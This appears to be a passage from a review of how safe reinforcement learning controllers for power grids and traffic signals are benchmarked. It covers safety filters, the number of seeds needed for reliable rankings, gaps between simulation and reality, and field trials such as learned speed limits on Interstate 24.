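A safety filter can gain a large advantage from its model of the grid. In Malik's outage test, the filter roughly tripled PPO's survival, from 50 steps to 158. This gain comes from consulting the simulator before acting, not from a better learning algorithm. Putting random actions through the same filter is a useful control for checking whether learning also helps. Under normal conditions, filtered random actions lasted 102 steps, compared with 188 for PPO with the filter, so learning did contribute something there.

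The filter was also weaker than its description as a hard guarantee implies. PPO with the filter had an average peak loading of 1.14 in the outage test, well above the thermal limit. The filter can reject an action that would overload a line, but taking no action instead doesn't help if the line is already overloaded.

Tree search draws on the same kind of knowledge. In the AlphaZero study, plain PPO with topology actions survived 3,250 steps. The original tree search, which used a learned policy, survived 7,250, and a version without a learned policy or learned value estimates survived 7,220. Zetto and colleagues themselves suggest that the intelligence may lie more in search and physical rules than in the learned policy.

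A shorter action list is a less obvious way to help an agent. On the 14-substation grid, PPO survived about twice as long with RL2Grid's 50 preselected actions as with the longer lists in MARL2Grid-TR and the AlphaZero study, although other differences between the studies contribute to the gap. Restricting the list can also hurt performance. In the AlphaZero study, a list of 203 actions that left out only redundant ones worked better than a list of 82 chosen to keep the grid secure after the loss of a line. This may be because the shorter list lacked some unusual but useful arrangements.

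Bagci and colleagues handle prior knowledge more carefully. Some flight routes cross closed airspace, which a planner can check before departure. Their proposed method masks these routes, so they also tested a Lagrangian baseline with the same mask. Unconstrained PPO had 1,325 violations in 3,000 test missions, and 1,000 of them were entries into closed airspace. Without the masked baseline, a reader might have credited the new method with avoiding violations that a map check prevents. However, the mask alone didn't make a learner safe. The worst results among the Lagrangian learners came from the masked version, where the violations were losses of aircraft.

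For a grid, the equivalent would be to give every method the same filter, or to compare filtered and unfiltered methods separately. The baselines should include a do-nothing controller with the filter, to show how safe the grid is without any learning.

### The computing cost of a reliable ranking

Even with equal tuning and knowledge, a few training runs may not show which method is better. In *Position*, Jordan, White and colleagues (2024) measured how many runs a reliable ranking takes. They ran eight standard algorithms about 334,000 times each on fourteen small, classic RL tasks, which gave them nearly exact scores. They then simulated ordinary studies by sampling 10 to 1,000 of these runs at a time, and checked how often the resulting confidence intervals contained the true scores.

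With few runs, the confidence intervals missed the true value too often. Jordan and colleagues recommend at least 100 seeds for each algorithm on each task, although the threshold in their own plots ranges from 10 to 100, depending on how they weight the tasks. Well-known papers typically use one to five seeds, so reliable intervals would take 20 to 50 times as much computing. Even with 100 seeds, the average interval was about 0.15 wide on a scale where most scores lie between 0 and 1. Identifying the best algorithm could take 1,000 seeds or more, unless one algorithm was clearly ahead on every task.

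These numbers are for returns on small tasks without safety costs, so they don't transfer directly to a grid. But on a grid, too, it should take more runs to tell similar methods apart, and each method added to a comparison should make it harder to identify a winner. Jordan and colleagues conclude that benchmark scores shouldn't be the only evidence for an algorithm.

Some statistics can reduce the number of training runs a comparison needs. The interquartile mean, for example, drops the best and worst quarters of the results before averaging, which makes it steadier than an ordinary mean. Jordan and colleagues acknowledge this advantage but prefer the ordinary mean because it includes the worst runs. Their objection is decisive for safety, because if four of twenty training runs produce a dangerous controller, the interquartile mean of the safety cost drops all four.

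Testing every method under the same conditions reduces the number of runs needed for a comparison, without discarding any. Bagci and colleagues give all learners the same sequence of training situations and the same test draws, so none benefits from easier missions. A grid study could test two controllers on the same months of demand and outages, then analyse the difference between their scores for each month. This removes the variation due to the months but not the variation between training runs.

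Faster simulators are the stronger reply. At PowerZooJax's 79 seconds per run on the 141-bus task, 100 seeds take about 2.2 hours. Jordan and colleagues allow for this case by assuming that an algorithm takes longer than a few minutes to run or that researchers lack thousands of processor cores. The reply doesn't yet apply to detailed transmission benchmarks, since MARL2Grid-TR's baselines would take about 2.4 million CPU hours with 100 seeds instead of five.

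When that many runs are not feasible, Jordan and colleagues recommend "scientific testing", their term for experiments that test how an algorithm works instead of ranking it against others. In their survey of 144 experimental RL papers from NeurIPS 2022, 91% compared performance but only 35% included a scientific test. The reward comparison in the AlphaZero study is an example from power grids. It changed one part of one algorithm, and the difference between 4,484 and 7,937 steps was large enough to see with four runs. Distinguishing the algorithm's original version from PPO, which was 83 steps behind, would take far more runs.

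## What a benchmark score says about a real system

A violation rate measured in a simulator describes only that simulator, no matter how many test episodes are run. It applies to a real grid or road if the simulator models the physics correctly, the test includes the relevant disturbances, and the safety cost matches what operators must avoid.

### When a simulated violation rate carries over

Errors in a simulator's physics matter most when a policy operates close to a limit, as efficient policies often do. In the earlier example, a house with solar panels absorbed just enough reactive power to hold its voltage at 1.05, the top of the permitted band. If the line's real resistance is 5% higher than the simulator's, the same action gives a voltage of 1.053. The policy has no violations in simulation but breaks the limit on the real line whenever the panels run at full output.

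Errors can also add up over an episode. Let $\epsilon$ be the largest probability, at any step, that the simulator and the real system move to different states after the same state and action. Over $T$ steps, the probabilities of a violation in the two systems satisfy

$$|p_{\text{real}}-p_{\text{sim}}|\ \le\ 1-(1-\epsilon)^T .$$

With $\epsilon=0.001$ and a 96-step day, the two can differ by up to 9 percentage points. Keeping the difference below one point over a month of five-minute steps requires an $\epsilon$ of about one in a million. This is a worst case, since many differences are harmless and a controller can correct others, but no grid model is close to that accurate.

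Disturbances matter because a violation rate is an average over conditions. Suppose a controller breaks a limit on 0.1% of normal days and on 20% of days with a failed sensor. If a sensor fails one day in fifty, the overall rate is about 0.5%, five times the rate in a test without sensor failures.

*Real-world validation of safe reinforcement learning* (2024) describes a home energy trial that shows how a simulation's safety cost can fail to register violations of a real limit. The simulation originally capped grid power at 9.2 kW. The real limit was 9.2 kVA of apparent power, which includes reactive power, and measurements during the trial showed that this corresponded to about 8.7 kW. A controller that drew 9 kW would have had a safety cost of zero in the original simulation while exceeding the real limit.

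### What grid simulators leave out

A power flow calculation gives the state of the grid after it has settled. It leaves out the fast transients in the seconds before that, when frequency and voltage can swing far enough to disconnect generators. Grid2Op's steps last five minutes and PowerGym's an hour, so a switching action that sets off a dangerous swing looks the same as a smooth one if the settled flows are within their limits. Su and colleagues list measures that would reveal the difference, such as the lowest frequency after a disturbance and the largest angle between generators' rotors, but the main scores of the grid benchmarks described earlier include neither.

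**Protection equipment.** Grid2Op allows a moderate overload to last about ten minutes before it disconnects the line. If a real relay disconnects the line sooner, before the controller acts, the power shifts to other lines and can overload them. Su and colleagues consider safe RL unsuitable for relay protection itself, because relays have to respond to every possible fault within milliseconds. A learned controller will therefore have to work alongside relays, and a simulator with simplified relays can hide bad interactions between them.

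**Security against a single loss.** In the earlier example of a city with three lines, the overload cost is zero until a line goes out of service, even though losing any one line would overload the other two. The N-1 standard would limit the three lines to a combined 200 MW instead of 240 MW. A benchmark could add a cost equal to the number of single failures that would cause an overload, which is three in this example. Computing that cost on a grid with 186 lines takes up to 186 extra power flow calculations per step. Random outages are a weaker test because they cover only the failures that happen to occur.

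The prepared time series in benchmarks rarely contain the combinations of weather, repairs and faulty records that trouble operators. Su and colleagues note that historical data on extreme weather are often too scarce to cover the possible states of the grid. A controller could therefore score well on typical days and fail in an ice storm, when a blackout would be especially harmful.

### What traffic simulators leave out

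Simulated drivers usually break fewer traffic rules than real ones. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026) uses real hourly traffic counts from an intersection in Kuwait, but it keeps some of SUMO's default driver settings and assumes that nobody runs a red light. The simulation therefore misses a risk that could grow with the number of phase changes. If a real driver ran the light at one phase change in a thousand, a controller that changes phase every ten seconds would face a red-light runner about every three hours, and one that changes every minute would face one about every 17 hours.

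Chen, Fang and Sadeh (2022) point out in *The Real Deal* that most simulations also give all cars the same size and the same speed on an open road. Real signals serve buses, emergency vehicles and pedestrians as well as cars. A person walking at 1.2 metres per second crosses a 12-metre road in 10 seconds, but someone walking at 0.8 metres per second needs 15. If the cross traffic gets a green light after 12 seconds, the slower person is still in the road, and a simulator without pedestrians does not record the danger.

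Traffic simulators usually give the controller exact queue lengths. On a real road, a broken detector that reports an empty lane could keep that lane at red indefinitely. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026) found that a learned controller reduced delay by 11% to 31% compared with well-tuned conventional control, but left sensor failures to future work.

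### Grid controllers with noisy data and wrong models

A grid controller depends on a communication network that can delay, lose or falsify measurements. *An AI-Enabled Hybrid Cyber-Physical Framework for Adaptive Control in Smart Grids* (2025) models all three, with delays of up to 120 milliseconds, a 5% chance of losing a message and occasional false readings. If a false reading shows 1.04 when a house's voltage is 1.07, the house appears safe, and the reading won't prompt the policy or a filter that relies on it to correct the voltage.

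*Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Congestion Management in Low-Voltage Grids* (Hoppe, Bouchkati and colleagues, 2026) measured how such errors affect violations. It used the layout of a real German grid with synthetic future demand. The controller can observe and adjust only 10% of the connection points. A classifier first predicts whether the grid has a violation, and a learned policy then cuts solar output or flexible demand to remove it.

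The noise test added random errors to the measurements, scaled to the manufacturer's stated accuracy. In the wrong-model test, a controller was trained on a copy of the grid in which each line's electrical properties had random errors, typically about 5%, and then tested on the original grid.

| Condition | Cases still in violation | Reduction in total violation |
|---|---|---|
| No control | 726 | 0% |
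| Accurate data and model | 60 | 98.9% |
| Half the stated noise | 65 | 98.9% |
| Wrong line properties | 301 | 79.6% |

With the full stated noise, the reduction was still 98.8%. The wrong model left five times as many cases in violation as the accurate one. A likely reason is that measurement noise changes direction from one reading to the next, while an error in a line's resistance persists. In this test, the errors made voltages look higher than they were, so the controller intervened too little. Errors in the other direction might have wasted energy. Most benchmarks train and test on the same grid model, so they can't detect problems caused by a wrong model.

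The classifier missed 119 violations with the wrong model, or 9.2% of the total. That implies about 1,290 violations instead of 726, so the two counts may use different definitions. The results don't cover the most extreme conditions, because Hoppe and colleagues excluded cases with voltages below 0.8 or above 1.2 per unit, which protection equipment would normally handle.

Training controllers against attacks may make them safer under attack. Amiri's *Robust Adversarial Training for Sequential Decision Making in Safety-Critical Cyber-Physical Systems* reports that, in tests on lane-keeping and grid voltage control, a learner trained this way had over 80% fewer safety violations than other learners under the strongest attacks. That figure compares different methods under attack, so it doesn't show how much the attacks raised any one controller's violation rate.

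### Traffic signals with delays and missing sensors

*Sim2Signal* (Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) trained signal controllers in one simulated environment and tested them in another that stood in for the real road. It first calibrated the two to give similar travel times, then introduced faults and other differences one at a time on ten road networks. Every fault or difference reduced performance. Delays of 20 to 60 seconds before a requested phase took effect reduced it most, but methods that predicted the traffic at the end of the delay recovered most of the loss. Fixes for bad sensor data were less reliable, and with failed detectors even the best one sometimes made traffic slower than no fix.

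These results are mostly about travel time. On the networks with realistic phase rules, the test environment ignores a forbidden phase change and keeps the current phase, so a bad request wastes time but creates no danger. Al Rafi and colleagues also leave pedestrians to future work.

*MDRC* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests a model that reconstructs missing sensor data before the signal controller uses it. The table gives average travel times in seconds for a version of MPLight, one of the learned controllers in RESCO, when a quarter or half of the sensors fail. Signals with fixed timings need no sensors, so these failures do not affect them.

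| Traffic data | Fixed timings | Quarter lost | Quarter lost, reconstructed | Half lost | Half lost, reconstructed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jinan 1 | 428 | 552 | 400 | 1,046 | 867 |
| Jinan 2 | 369 | 491 | 313 | 1,083 | 559 |
| Jinan 3 | 383 | 403 | 338 | 1,061 | 655 |
| Hangzhou 1 | 496 | 479 | 344 | 868 | 395 |
| Hangzhou 2 | 407 | 374 | 347 | 634 | 355 |

When a quarter of the sensors are lost, the learned controller with reconstructed data gives shorter travel times than fixed timings on all five data sets. When half are lost, it does so only in Hangzhou, and in Jinan switching to fixed timings would work better. An engineer can use results like these to decide when a fallback should take over, which isn't possible from a single score under perfect sensing. The study measures travel time, not conflicts or collisions, so it doesn't show whether junctions became more dangerous.

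### Learned speed limits on Interstate 24

The most detailed field evidence comes from a motorway near Nashville, Tennessee. *Real-World Deployment and Assessment* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that sets the speed limits on 67 overhead signs along 17 miles of Interstate 24. Every 30 seconds, a policy trained in simulation with MAPPO chooses a limit between 30 and 70 mph for each sign. From January 2024 the policy ran in a shadow trial, receiving live data but not controlling the signs. It took control on 8 March and made about 34 million decisions over the next six months.

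Several safeguards constrain the policy. An action mask keeps the speed limit from falling by more than 10 mph between one sign and the next. Correction rules then keep limits close to the actual traffic speed and below the legal maximum, and remove a high limit that appears between two lower ones. The traffic centre's software checks the result again before the signs change.

The correction rules left the policy's choices unaltered 81% of the time westbound and 87% eastbound. The figure of up to 98% in the study's abstract excludes signs with a lower legal maximum, which need correcting whenever traffic is light. Even without those signs, the share was only 86.5% in the eastbound peak hours. A masked choice counts as unaltered in all these figures, so they don't show how often the mask blocked the policy's preferred action.

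To assess the warnings, Zhang and colleagues checked whether drivers about to slow below 30 mph had just passed a sign showing 30. They had in 98.0% of cases according to the roadside radar data that the controller itself uses, but in 88.6% according to much finer data from cameras that track individual vehicles. A benchmark that scores a controller on the same coarse observations it acts on could overstate safety in the same way. The learned system still did better than the earlier rule-based one, which gave correct warnings in 74.4% of cases according to the camera data.

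The crash results are much less certain. Zhang and colleagues compared crashes in the year before the first variable speed limits were introduced in June 2023 with crashes in the year after.

| Crashes per month | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Signs showing reduced limits | 18.4 | 15.8 |
| Signs showing the maximum | 23.6 | 26.5 |
| Total | 42.0 | 42.3 |

For the earlier year, the researchers worked out from traffic data when the signs would have shown reduced limits. The abstract reports a 26% reduction, apparently by adding the 14% fall in the first row to the 12% rise in the second. Dividing one ratio by the other gives 24%. However, the total hardly changed, although traffic grew by 6.6%, and the 14% fall, from 18.4 to 15.8, is small enough to be chance. Secondary crashes, which follow an earlier crash, halved from 7.2 to 3.6 a month, which is less likely to be chance. But the learned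 policy controlled the signs for only about the last three and a half months of the second year, so neither result separates its effect from that of the rule-based system.

### Trials in power systems and on signal hardware

Learned controllers in power systems have mostly run single plants or buildings. Su and colleagues list four gas turbines, four coal-fired power stations in China and several cooling systems. In experiments of 60 to 90 minutes at the coal plants, a controller trained with a Lagrangian method on one to two years of recorded data raised combustion efficiency by up to 0.52%. At two commercial sites, learned cooling control saved about 9% and 13% of energy. In Google's data centres, the local control system verifies each action before carrying it out. None of these projects switches transmission lines or controls voltage on a public distribution grid, which are the tasks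 that the main grid benchmarks simulate. Su and colleagues consider safe RL unsuitable for core grid dispatch at present because it may occasionally break a constraint.

The home energy trial ran from April to June 2024 with a safety layer that could override the controllers. The trial lost 19 of its 67 days, some of them to a software crash and a broken meter. Few simulated tests include either kind of failure.

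Li and colleagues also connected a signal-control system to roadside radars and a commercial signal controller for 9.16 hours. The system produced a decision in 99.79% of its one-second cycles, and no recommendation fell outside the signal plan. The commercial controller enforced the timing rules throughout. Even if the 32,389 cycles were independent, the formula for test records with no failures would still allow about eight bad recommendations a day. Li and colleagues timed the reconstruction model separately from the 9.16-hour run, at about 28 milliseconds.

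No one compared a simulated violation rate with a measured one in this test or, going by Su and colleagues' descriptions, in the power projects. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) came closest with their Interstate 24 study, *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers*. They found that real observations differed more from simulated ones than from real observations on other days, but didn't compare violations. Much of the data for that comparison already exists, because the field logs show how often each correction rule acted. Running the same policy and rules in the simulator would give the matching simulated rates.

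### What a safety case adds

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Safety and Trustworthiness in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Dearstyne, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues, 2025) proposes SAFE-RL, a framework for the learned parts of cyber-physical systems. Its three goals are readiness for the real world, risk management, and human control. These divide into ten subgoals with 17 questions, and developers have to support each answer with evidence. The framework uses questions because conventional safety cases start from a claim that the system is safe, which can encourage people to look only for evidence that confirms it.

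A benchmark can provide some of the evidence needed to assess a real system. PowerZooJax's stress splits, for example, help to show whether testing covered varied conditions. But a score gives no evidence that the controller can recognise an unfamiliar situation, that a fallback will take over if the controller fails, that an operator can intervene, or that the logs would let investigators explain an accident. For a traffic signal, that missing evidence might include a sensor-failure alarm, a tested switch to fixed timings and a record of every phase request.

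Two of the paper's authors and an outside expert tried the framework on drones and small ground vehicles. One of them, when asked how their system would detect unfamiliar states, had no complete answer and assumed the drone would already have some form of anomaly detection. Exposing a gap like this is useful, but the framework doesn't set a maximum violation rate or specify how much testing is enough. Operators and regulators still have to decide both. Su and colleagues expect regulators to demand strong theoretical guarantees, thorough validation and controllers whose decisions people can interpret.

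### Testing methods and certifying controllers

Benchmark developers can reply that their suites are meant to test methods, not to certify controllers. Pan and colleagues and Ji and colleagues imply this in their cautions about their own suites. It is a fair answer to anyone who quotes a simulated violation rate as the rate to expect on a real network.

The argument is less convincing for rankings, because a simulator's omissions can favour one method over another. For example, perfect measurements favour safety filters that depend on them, and leaving out transients favours controllers that switch often. In LibSignal, changing the simulator moved MaxPressure from sixth place to first. Benchmark developers could check for this by adding the missing faults one at a time, as Al Rafi and colleagues do, and reporting whether the ranking changes.
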